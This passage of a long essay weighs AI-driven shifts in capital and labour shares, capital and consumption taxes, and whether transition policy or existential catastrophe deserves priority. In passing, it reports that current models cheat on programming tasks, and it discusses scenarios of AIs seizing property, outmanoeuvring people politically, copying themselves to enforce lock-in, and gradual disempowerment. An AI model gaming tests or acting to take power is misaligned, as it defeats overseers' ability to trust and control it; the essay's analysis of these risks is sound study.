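The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise to 70 or 80 percent but doubts that it would approach 100. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task, labour's share vanishes only if capital grows without limit. With σ at 2, capital per worker would have to grow about 800-fold to cut labour's share from 60 percent to 5. Investors will buy another machine only if it earns enough to cover depreciation plus the 3 to 5 percent a year that savers require to postpone spending. AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value each year as better models come out, in which case the return would have to stay above roughly 33 percent, however many machines already existed.

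Obsolescence may be a weaker limit than this suggests. A chip loses value when a better one comes out at the same price, but its owner then gets more computing power from the next purchase. Shortages of land or energy would set a firmer limit. A capital share of 80 percent would still be enough to upset public finances, since wages would then make up only a fifth of income.

People may also go on wanting things that only other people can provide, such as live concerts. Trammell examines this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using an imaginary consumer whose satisfaction is

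10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can give this consumer up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods only 1. Yet if L stays at 1 while K grows from 1 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9 to 99 percent. The consumer has so many machine-made goods by then that another is worth almost nothing.

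Trammell doubts that a real economy would behave this way, because companies keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers, but they bought cars and smartphones instead. Wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6 percent of US GDP. Human performances also take up time that people could spend on machine-made entertainment, which may become much better. Trammell concludes that demand for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share but not reverse it.

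Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, is less sure. When Patel interviewed him and Trammell together in June 2026, Imas argued that performers are the wrong comparison. A patient might pay extra for a human doctor to deliver the diagnosis even if machines did the rest of the doctor's job, and many occupations could survive in this form. Nobody has good data on how much extra people would pay.

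Some policy institutes see no reason to change the tax base. The Cato Institute (2026) finds that US workers' share of net income is close to its historical average of 69 percent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology. This is good evidence that the problem has not arrived, but weaker evidence about the future, since Trammell and Patel agree that the economy has needed workers up to now.

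### Who would bear a tax on capital

Albrecht's other objection is that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on a return of 5 percent after tax. If the government takes half of all capital income, a project has to earn 10 percent before tax, and investors stop building projects that would earn less. Workers then have fewer machines, so their wages fall. A worldwide agreement would stop investors from moving to another country, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

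In this extreme case, workers would be worse off in the long run even if they received all the revenue. Savers still get their 5 percent, so the loss of output falls entirely on everyone else. Real savers are probably less responsive, but the loss could still be large. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the journalist Chris Dorrell cites an International Monetary Fund study of AI and inequality among British households. In its model, a 15 percent tax on capital income reduced inequality, but households lost more than twice as much income as the tax raised.

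Albrecht's objection matters most while people still earn substantial wages. In the world Trammell and Patel describe, wages would be a tiny part of income, but the economist Tom Holden raises a different objection, quoted in economist Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *Taxation in a strong AI world*. Today a capital tax makes the economy smaller but does not permanently slow its growth, which depends on new technology. Holden argues that if capital is essentially the only input, the tax slows growth itself. For example, an economy that earns 20 percent on its capital and reinvests everything grows 38-fold in twenty years. If a tax takes a quarter of the return and people spend the proceeds, it grows only 16-fold.

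Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would damage growth more than it does today, but they would accept that to limit inequality. Holden, like Korinek and Lockwood, would tax consumption instead. In passages added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel concede that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would not discourage saving, but they point out that ownership would still concentrate because large investors would still earn better returns. They therefore want a tax with higher rates on larger fortunes.

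The remaining disagreement is partly about what the tax is for. Zvi would be content for other people to own galaxies as long as everyone lived very well, and thinks a very small tax could pay for that in such a rich economy. But Zvi also takes seriously the worry that great wealth turns into political power. If that is the main danger, giving everyone an income is not enough, and it matters who owns the capital.

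In the June interview, Trammell suggested separating how a government raises money from how it spends it. The government could use a broad tax, such as one on consumption, to buy shares and hand them out to everyone. Imas saw an advantage over a basic income because people would own the shares, while a basic income would leave them dependent on whoever was in power. The government would still have to choose which shares to buy, and it might miss the companies that end up with most of the gains. Trammell is now fairly hopeful about this, because most large American companies are already public and AI could make it cheaper for others to go public.

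Cowen proposes narrower taxes, on homes in good locations, on luxuries such as paintings and yachts, and on health care. A tax on good locations is largely a tax on land, so it would do little harm to investment. Taxing yachts would raise less, since rich people can easily buy something else. A tax on health care could raise a great deal if people live longer and spend more on it, but sick people would pay the most. Cowen is thinking of a nearer future than Trammell and Patel are, when machines are still far from a perfect substitute for workers and cheaper services may raise real wages. Zvi notes that these taxes would fall only on humans, a serious gap if AIs come to own much of the economy.

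### Futures that go badly without a catastrophe

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent still sees an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. If it is avoided, people will need incomes, and old people will need pensions. This is a reason to give transition policy some attention, but not 80 percent of the effort, because a catastrophe would do more harm. Some of the harm from a poorly managed transition could also be lasting. In the world Trammell and Patel describe, a family that had spent its capital could never rebuild it by working.

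People could suffer well before full automation. Patel asked Imas and Trammell about a "messy middle", a scenario from the researcher Molly Kinder in which AI takes many people's jobs without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thought this possible but unlikely, because AI that could replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow very fast. Imas was more worried about a slow decline. Telephone companies replaced their operators with machines from about 1920 to 1940, and many of the operators ended up in worse-paid work. Governments would probably treat a sudden two- or three-point rise in the unemployment rate as an emergency, as they did Covid, but they might do nothing about a gradual loss of good jobs.

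Better unemployment insurance or a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, would help these workers sooner than a worldwide tax on capital. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards is not worried that AI will create a class of permanently idle Americans, but still wants the government to fix the safety net. So part of the case for reform holds even if Trammell and Patel are wrong about automation.

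### Unemployment and democracy

Dorrell worries most that mass unemployment could destroy democracy. Voters who lose their livelihoods may turn against the political system, just when their government has less money to help them. Taxes on employment brought in about 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. Dorrell points to Germany, where unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler took power. In the early 2010s, trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose.

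These cases show that unemployment can weaken a democracy, but not that it is enough to end one. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but the United States remained a democracy. So did Greece and Spain, where unemployment passed 25 percent in 2013. Germany had also lost a war and lived through hyperinflation.

Those countries were also in slumps, so they had less money to share out. AI could put people out of work while the economy grew quickly, and a government able to tax that growth could replace their lost incomes. Tax and benefit reform might therefore protect democracy better than the history suggests, if people mainly resent losing income. But Cowen, whom Dorrell also quotes, expects a "massive fight" with people who trained their children for a different kind of world, and cash might not satisfy them. American dockworkers, for example, went on strike over automation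 and won protection against fully automated equipment.

The argument from unemployment assumes that some human government, elected or not, stays in charge, but it should still interest people who worry about permanent harm. Trammell and Patel observe that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolution much more easily, so a dictatorship that took over during the disruption might be very hard to remove.

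### Who is suited to the work

An economist in a finance ministry who believes every warning about AI catastrophe may still do the most good by working on taxes. Suppose alignment matters ten times as much as tax reform. The economist would still do more good in tax reform if they would achieve less than a tenth as much in alignment. Most tax specialists would probably achieve far less than a tenth as much.

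*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) is a good example of specialists doing work that few alignment researchers could do. It examines long-term scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a higher capital share in different ways, and assesses what each would mean for US federal debt. Elmendorf used to direct the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for Congress.

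However, economists could work on AI risk without studying alignment. They could study who should pay for AI accidents or how competition can lead companies to neglect safety, and *The Economics of p(doom)* applied economic models to extinction. The argument from skill is therefore stronger for ministry officials than for academic economists, who can choose their subjects.

### Neglect by safety researchers

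*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, criticises the AI safety field for concentrating on misuse and existential risk and paying too little attention to AI's longer-term effects on society. It cites research on online labour markets, where the release of ChatGPT led to a 21 percent drop in job posts for writing and coding, and image generators led to a 17 percent drop in posts for image creation. Effects on the whole economy have been harder to find. In June 2026 Imas saw almost none in the data, except perhaps slower hiring of junior programmers.

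Hazra and colleagues consider the objection that safety research should deal only with catastrophes because so much more is at stake. Following the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, they reply that economic harms can build up until they cause a catastrophe. Inequality and weaker learning, for instance, could polarise and destabilise a society. On this view, work and wages would already fall within the field's purpose, but they do not explain how polarisation would lead to a catastrophe. They also argue that people are poor judges of long-term catastrophic risks. That may be true, but it is also a problem for forecasts of full automation.

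Hazra and colleagues ask for attention to the future of work in addition to catastrophic risks, which is a weaker claim than their title suggests. They want better unemployment insurance and retraining, royalties for people whose work trains AI, watermarks on AI-generated content, and open models whose data and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can use. These proposals have little to do with taxes or pensions.

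Open models could spread the gains from AI, but they could also make a catastrophe more likely, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. Trammell said in the June interview that if many companies have equally good models, none has enough of a lead to slow down for safety. Trammell would rather have a leading company with widely distributed shares, so that the public benefits from its profits and the company still has some room to slow down. People who take catastrophe seriously therefore have a reason to prefer spreading the ownership of AI companies to spreading the models.

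## The case for putting catastrophe first

Trammell and Patel ask who will own the wealth that AI produces. Many people who work on existential risk think that question comes too early, because the answer matters only if humans survive and stay in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the starkest version of this view. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods.

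In the book's online supplement, *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the world can have several serious problems at once. They think AI stands out because so much money is driving the danger forward, whereas investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses. They ask readers to imagine that nuclear power plants earned more the further their owners enriched the uranium, but would ignite the atmosphere at some unknown level of enrichment, and that half a dozen companies were enriching it as fast as they could. In that world, even a perfect tax on the plants might not prevent the catastrophe.

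### A tax code needs living taxpayers

A pension formula can help people only if they are alive and their government has not lost control to AI, and a well-funded pension scheme does not by itself keep anyone alive. Preventing a catastrophe keeps every later reform possible.

This is true, but it supports a smaller conclusion than it seems to. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if people avoid it, with the subscript 0 for doing nothing and 1 for taking the action. The gain is

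(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 percent and the future is then worth 100. Raising that chance by one percentage point adds 1. A reform that makes that future 1 percent better adds 0.8, a fifth less than it would if survival were certain. If the chance of survival were only 20 percent, the same reform would add 0.2.

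People who put catastrophe first also have to argue that tax and pension reform would improve the surviving future very little. A reform that improved it by 0.01 percent would be worth about a hundredth as much as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. They usually expect the improvement to be this small because later generations could correct a bad tax system themselves.

### What can be undone

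England and Wales introduced a poll tax in 1990 and replaced it three years later, but extinction would be permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases a general rule on this difference in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argues that many theories of value make even a small reduction in existential risk enormously valuable, because the whole future is at stake. His rule, "maxipok", is that people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. By that rule, pension reform counts only to the extent that it changes this probability.

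The value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how safe the world would be afterwards. According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that a high risk in every century makes the future less valuable, because people would probably not live to enjoy much of it. If the risk were 20 percent in every century, humanity could expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five, a gain of one century rather than millions of years. Those who put AI first can reply that AI is a danger humanity has to get through once, and that aligned AI would keep later risks low. Much of the argument from irreversibility therefore depends on this optimistic view of later risks.

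MacAskill and Assadi object that outcomes other than extinction could also be permanent. In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction, which a strong world government would remove. But the government would also be more authoritarian, and would make the future 5 percent worse for as long as it lasted. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without the government, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet Maxipok implies choosing the government.

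Bostrom defends the rule by arguing that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between, because a decent civilisation would gradually become an almost ideal one. If so, smaller improvements to the future hardly matter. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, and rival groups might divide up space and use their shares well or badly. But a reply to the essay *Against Maxipok* points out that Bostrom himself called maxipok, at best, a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can be a good guide to most decisions even if there is a counterexample about world government.

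The more important disagreement is over what else might last. MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse once it is reached, is at least as likely this century as extinction. They describe two ways it could happen:

- **Enforcement by AI:** An AI system with the job of upholding a constitution could copy itself, keep backups in many places, and compare itself with the original version to check that its goals had not drifted. No human police force or court can do that.
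- **Settlement of space:** Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever claimed them first could hold them indefinitely.

Short-lived events could also have permanent effects. A dictator who held power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty years, and reach AGI before they ended.

This is a good reply to the claim that only extinction is irreversible, but it supports work on taxes and pensions less than it first appears to. MacAskill and Assadi's list of things that might last includes the goals of the first AGI systems, the legal status of digital beings and whether powerful countries remain democracies. It doesn't include contribution rates or retirement ages, which a parliament can change through ordinary legislation. It is less clear whether the ownership of capital belongs on the list. In the world Trammell and Patel describe, people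 without capital could never catch up by working, so a distribution of wealth that a legislature failed to correct in time might last. A worldwide tax treaty might also last, along with any mistakes in it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, and a tax treaty could include an expiry date for the same reason.

### What the economic models take for granted

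A second objection is to the forecasts on which the case for reform depends. Zvi grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several premises they leave unstated. In Zvi's account, they assume that humans survive and thrive, still own most of the capital, and can still invest sensibly when AI outmatches their minds. They also assume that everyone respects property claims, however large, and that a human government can collect taxes from whoever owes them. Zvi sees these as the important questions about such a world, and the division of wealth among humans as a minor one.

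Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a broader criticism of post-AGI economics in February 2026, with Trammell and Patel's essay as one of the examples. An economic model reduces a very complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, and the difficult part is choosing what to keep. Economists made those choices for a world of human beings, and Kulveit thinks several of them would fail:

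- **Property:** Most models simply assume that owners keep what they own. In practice a property right is often an entry in a database, and it means something only if a state has the power and the will to enforce it.
- **Preferences:** Models treat people's wants as fairly stable and their own. Next to much more capable AI, adults might be more like five-year-olds with their parents, who can easily change what a child wants.
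- **Capital and labour:** Capital is something people own, and labour is something people do. An AI system might multiply like capital, take decisions like a worker, and perhaps own itself.
- **Consumption:** Economists ultimately measure an economy by what it does for human consumers. If AIs had goals and money of their own, their spending might count as consumption too.

Kulveit gives a sum to show how quickly such doubts add up. Imagine that an analysis ignores ten questions, any of which could reverse its conclusion, and that on each there is a 60 percent chance that the usual assumption is right. The chance that all ten are right is

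0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

which is 0.6 percent. This is the correct answer if the ten are independent. It is also correct if each 60 percent is the chance that an assumption holds given that all the earlier ones do, but Kulveit does not say that.

The ten assumptions seem unlikely to be independent. Human ownership, enforceable property and a government that answers to people would all be more likely if AI did what people wanted. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that it does, and that each assumption then has a 90 percent chance of being right, and a 15 percent chance otherwise. Each assumption is still 60 percent likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold rises to about 21 percent. If the ten were always either all right or all wrong, that chance would be 60 percent.

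Some pairs of assumptions, however, conflict, so the chance that both are right is lower than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. Economists often argue that people will keep their jobs because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent operating. Kulveit points out that an AI system can start another copy of itself and do both jobs, so the human wage can be no higher than the price of running the copy. Economists who treat AI as capital that anyone can reproduce therefore weaken their own reason for expecting people to earn a living.

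The calculation also tests only whether the forecast is right, and the policy advice could be good even if it isn't. If AIs came to own half the economy, a model in which humans owned everything would be wrong, but the country would still need a way to tax capital. The same arithmetic also weakens forecasts of catastrophe. If an argument for extinction depends on six independent steps, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all six happen is only 26 percent. *On Owning Galaxies* instead describes human existence as a brittle state that depends on many specific conditions, most of which a superintelligence would have no reason to maintain. Much of the dispute is about which side has more to explain, and multiplying probabilities will not settle that.

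Kulveit doesn't object to narrow models if economists state their assumptions clearly. Trammell and Ho do this in *Controlling the Capital After AGI*, which compares ways to distribute public money and explicitly sets aside how the state would raise it. Kulveit's criticism applies most to short summaries that reach more readers than the papers but omit these assumptions. It gives governments good reason not to rely entirely on one model's ranking of taxes, but it doesn't justify failing to plan.

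### Whether property would survive

Taxation depends on enforceable property more than on any of the other assumptions. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property has always depended on power. The Spanish had better weapons than the Aztecs and took their gold. A chief executive whose superintelligent AI obeyed only him would probably not resign just because the board had a legal right to remove him. Even if an AI nominally respected contracts, it could probably persuade people to sign away what they owned.

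Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the essay with a scenario in which property survives. AI companies already train their models to follow a written specification, which includes serving users well and obeying the law. If that method keeps working as models improve, nobody needs to redesign society in the middle of the transition. Officials ask their aligned AI for advice and follow it, and society changes gradually, with money still in use. Another commenter objects that today's models still cheat on programming tasks, so they have not fully absorbed the specification. Alexander accepts that no present method fully works. He claims only that if humanity survives, something like this may be why. In that case, humanity and property would tend to survive together, as in the calculation that gave 21 percent.

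Others would give AIs a reason to respect property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, though both would prefer peace. They would let AIs make contracts and hold property, as companies do. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property would have something to lose from a revolt, and that each would fear losing its own property if seizing property became normal.

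Zvi objects that AIs would invest better than people, so they would end up with nearly all the capital even if they never broke a law. He also objects that AIs might agree to take what humans had left and go on respecting one another's property, as people have often done to groups that had wealth but no power. The fear that their own property would be taken next would stop the AIs only if they saw humans as part of the same group. Assadi's proposal might therefore save lives but not the tax base, and governments would then depend on something like Korinek and Lockwood's tax on AIs.

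### Redistribution in a very rich world

Even if the assumptions all hold and people keep both their lives and their governments, putting catastrophe first might still be right, because sharing the wealth could be easy by then. A country with an average income of 100 would have to spend 40 percent of its national income to pay everyone 40 today. If the economy grows twentyfold and the payment stays the same, that share falls to 2 percent.

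Zvi thinks what happens next depends on who holds power. If voters do, they will respond to extreme inequality with massive redistribution, perhaps including confiscation of the largest fortunes. If a small group of people controls the AI, they will probably give away some wealth and keep the power. If AIs are in control, they will decide the outcome. Tax policy from the 2020s does not seem to matter much in any of these cases, because voters would redistribute anyway and neither oligarchs nor AIs would be bound by an old tax code.

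In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander also expects voters to change their minds about great fortunes. People who tolerate them today because capitalism makes the economy grow might be less generous to immortal plutocrats who no longer do anything. High enough taxes would stop fortunes from growing faster than the economy and eventually make everyone equal, which Alexander considers "pretty likely". In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026), Alexander describes capture by oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of plenty.

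But the payment is cheap only if people are content with a fixed standard of living. Keeping everyone at 40 percent of the average income would cost 40 percent of national income, however rich the country became. Zvi also agrees with the economist Paul Novosad that public support for a generous welfare state seems to be shrinking, and hopes, without much confidence, that abundance would reverse this. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast of massive redistribution. Voters might also lose the power to choose it. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once armies and companies no longer need human labour. If so, aligning AI would not be enough to ensure that people keep control.

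Abundance also has to arrive before people run out of money. Alexander acknowledges this in *Open Thread 415*, where he says it is important not to be very poor and to have enough capital to last through the transition. About a quarter of Americans have no capital. For them, unemployment insurance and pensions during the transition are worth having even if everyone is rich afterward.

### Whether extreme inequality would then matter

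Zvi would be content to let other people own galaxies, and he doubts that inequality alone would be a problem in such a world. He cites a recent analysis in *Nature* that pooled many studies and found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. One reader objected that what matters is whether a very unequal society stays stable enough to keep its democracy and property rights, and that surveys of well-being can't show this.

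Another reader argued that a few owners could take nearly everything. If twenty people end up with 99 percent of the universe and use it in ways that benefit nobody else, the rest of civilisation can be only a hundredth as big as it might have been. Or, if living uses up energy and the universe holds a finite amount, everyone else gets a hundredth of the lifespan, say 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. The people who ran out would find this as unfair as freezing to death because the rich had taken all the firewood, even though both lifespans feel like forever today.

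*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) develops the same thought. A second mansion adds little to anyone's life, but a second galaxy might double how long its owner can live. The essay proposes giving everyone a share of space that they cannot sell, lease or use as collateral. It cites post-Soviet Russia as a warning. The government there gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. Leaving most of space unallocated for now would also help, because later generations could correct mistakes in the first division.

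The strength of this objection depends on whether a life a hundred times as long is anything like a hundred times as good, and people disagree about that even for ordinary lifespans. If it is, the first division of space matters, and it would be very hard to correct later. Zvi doubts the whole scenario, asking how anyone could tax a galaxy when nothing travels faster than light, but that difficulty is also a reason to get the first division right. This adds the ownership of space to the short list of economic questions whose answers might be as permanent as extinction, though it doesn't make payroll taxes more urgent.

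### What holders of this view want from transition policy

Few people who put catastrophe first think transition policy is worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they are not asking anyone to ignore other issues, and in *Keep the Coalition Large* they urge people who care about other problems with AI to work on them, though not as part of the campaign against superintelligence. Zvi thinks a government should certainly tax natural resources on Earth, and rejects the idea that free markets alone would provide for everyone, because people without wages or capital would starve no matter how cheap goods became. But Zvi strongly opposes a wealth tax now, and says one proposed in California would destroy San Francisco as a centre of the technology industry.

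The most detailed plan from this side, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), includes a large cash payment to citizens. It is a year-by-year scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who recommend this course rather than predict it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips, which lets them delay superintelligence until 2040 while they work on alignment. AI still takes over most work, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the government pays each citizen a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Alexander calls this "very easy to afford".

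In the scenario, the agreement on chips comes first and the dividend follows several years later. That order is plausible if growth is as fast as Kokotajlo and colleagues expect, because there would be little money for a dividend any sooner. But they also assume that the United States makes only good decisions and that trustworthy AI advisers persuade voters and politicians. The scenario therefore shows that a country growing that fast could pay for a dividend, but not whether a real Congress would pass one.

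## The case that losing wages and losing control are one problem

In *AI 2040*, the US government pays every citizen a large dividend after most Americans have stopped working. Some researchers doubt that a real government would keep paying, because people whose work nobody needs would have little power to make it do so. They warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence without any sudden takeover. If they are right, protecting livelihoods and preventing an existential catastrophe are partly the same task.

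At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Twitter users mocked the senator. About two years later, Jess Whittlestone argued in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that the two threats might be more closely related than they sound, because if AI did almost all the work, people might have too little power to secure the resources they need to live.

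### How people lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections and consumer choice give people some control over governments and companies. These institutions also cannot function without people, so they have to keep them reasonably well off and cooperative. This influence is less visible than voting or buying, but it may matter more.

Companies need workers, so they have to pay them, and they sell most of what they make to people spending those wages. Household spending is about 70 percent of US GDP. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and they collect more tax from a healthy and educated workforce. States that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, an argument that Kulveit and colleagues take partly from the sociologist Charles Tilly. Even a dictator needs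 people to staff the police, and the police can refuse an order to shoot, or they can stand aside while others overthrow the government.

AI could remove each of these needs without anyone intending to weaken human control. A company that keeps people in charge of hiring and purchasing may lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI decide. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers more reason to use AI. As AI companies grow, they can spend more to lobby against any rule that would slow the shift to AI.

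Workers' leverage depends on how much production would stop if they went on strike. Today a few thousand power-station workers could shut down a country. If labour's share of income fell to 9 percent, as it does in Restrepo's formula after computing power grows a millionfold, a strike by all human workers would reduce economic output by only 9 percent.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay rich but have less and less say. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, who have modern tools and wider audiences for their art but little influence over the countries they live in. In the more severe one, people could go hungry while the economy booms, because AI operations outbid them for land and energy and companies stop supplying things that only humans need.

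Neither outcome is an existential catastrophe if people can reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A country that depended on AI to write its laws, but could still vote to stop, would not be permanently disempowered. The best reason to fear that the loss would be permanent is probably the automation of the police and army, since a government that could detect and break up every protest in advance would never have to give in.

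### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. Rentier states live mainly on income from a natural resource, so they depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner report that many scholars have argued oil makes a state more likely to have autocratic rule, weak institutions, civil conflict and slow growth.

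Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose their financial reason to invest in people. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but somebody has to fund the schools. Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so an oil state has a reason to develop other industries, and it still needs people to run its army and ministries.

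But oil states vary a great deal. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies, and each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Irwin and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that governments should adopt a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so. Oman's record shows they are wrong to list it among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

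The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that the difference arose because rulers who feared revolt built welfare states. This supports the idea that leverage matters, but Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt hopeless.

Norway is more encouraging. It had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Today's rich democracies would start from a similar position.

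However, oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norway still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Transformative AI would be a much harder test. If the labour share fell to 5 percent and EU tax rates stayed the same, labour would provide only about 9 percent of the revenue from labour and capital taxes, a situation no democracy has yet faced.

### Whether aligned AI would be enough

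Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, considers AI agents that have the wrong goals and can do everything better than people. They might exterminate humanity, but they could also win by earning more, investing better and outmanoeuvring people in politics. Grace thinks unemployment would just be the most visible part of this defeat, because people who were no use at any job would be unlikely to be good at political strategy. Asking whether someone fears unemployment or extinction more is like asking whether drivers wear seatbelts to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

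Grace accepts that losing wages and losing control can happen separately. AI that cared about people could leave them unemployed but safe, and a very capable hostile AI could kill people who still had jobs. If people lost their jobs but kept their other sources of influence, the upheaval would be terrible but would probably not cause extinction.

Grace thinks the root of the problem is AI with the wrong goals, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because competition would reward the owners who relied least on other people. Aligned AI would presumably help, since it could warn its users that they were losing control and negotiate for them. But the people who gained from this shift would have AI systems working for them too.

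Drago and Laine worry most about what powerful people would do with obedient AI. They expect progress to be slow enough for several countries and companies to share power, with no single AI taking over. When a reader asked why *The Intelligence Curse* seemed to avoid mentioning extinction, one of the two replied that the case for alignment work holds even if the risks are catastrophic but fall short of extinction. Whittlestone is more tentative than the others, and notes that the whole scenario depends on the assumption that people cannot keep high-level control over the AI systems that run the economy.

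This disagreement affects how to divide effort. If Grace is right, solving alignment would remove the worst of both dangers, which supports putting catastrophe first. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a world that had solved alignment would still need new ways to keep governments and markets working for people. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this.

### When the two problems come apart

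A hostile AI that wanted the land and energy people own would have a reason to take them even if everyone had a job, just as an invading army takes land whether or not its owners are employed. People can also live well without working, as many retired people do, if they have enough money and the law protects them, so the danger to them would come from AI that ignored the law.

This objection is right about a sudden takeover, which no tax or pension reform would prevent. It is weaker for a slow loss of control, because the law depends on police officers, judges and legislators, who are among the people AI would replace. An informal post, *Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk*, suggests that even without full automation, mass unemployment could leave a government too weak and divided to respond to a dangerous AI.

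Elections are also a safeguard against losing control to AI, as long as officials do what voters decide. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a type of human-owned company through which AI agents could act. It answers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment partly by arguing that people could still elect representatives to regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while politicians increasingly depend on AI to draft laws, and even to tell them what the law is. Electing a new government might then change very little.

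In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback loops that make the danger worse, and no meaningful resistance. Jedlička expects people to organise, perhaps well before the most advanced AI arrives, because they will react to what they think is coming. This is plausible, and early resistance would be the most effective, since a strike works only while employers still need workers. But resistance might have to succeed in many countries at once, because otherwise the countries that automated fastest would gain an advantage.

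The size of that advantage depends on how much the other countries give up. Drago and Laine warn that a state which taxed AI to pay a basic income could fall behind its rivals. Suppose two countries each earn 20 percent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 2 percent of its income on its people. Once the economy has grown twentyfold, that 2 percent is enough to give everyone 40 percent of the old average income. After fifty years, the first economy is only about 18 percent larger. If the second country spent 40 percent of its income, the first would be about twice as large after ten years. So competition between states seems more likely to deprive people of an equal share of the wealth than of a basic standard of living.

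### Why countries pay pensions

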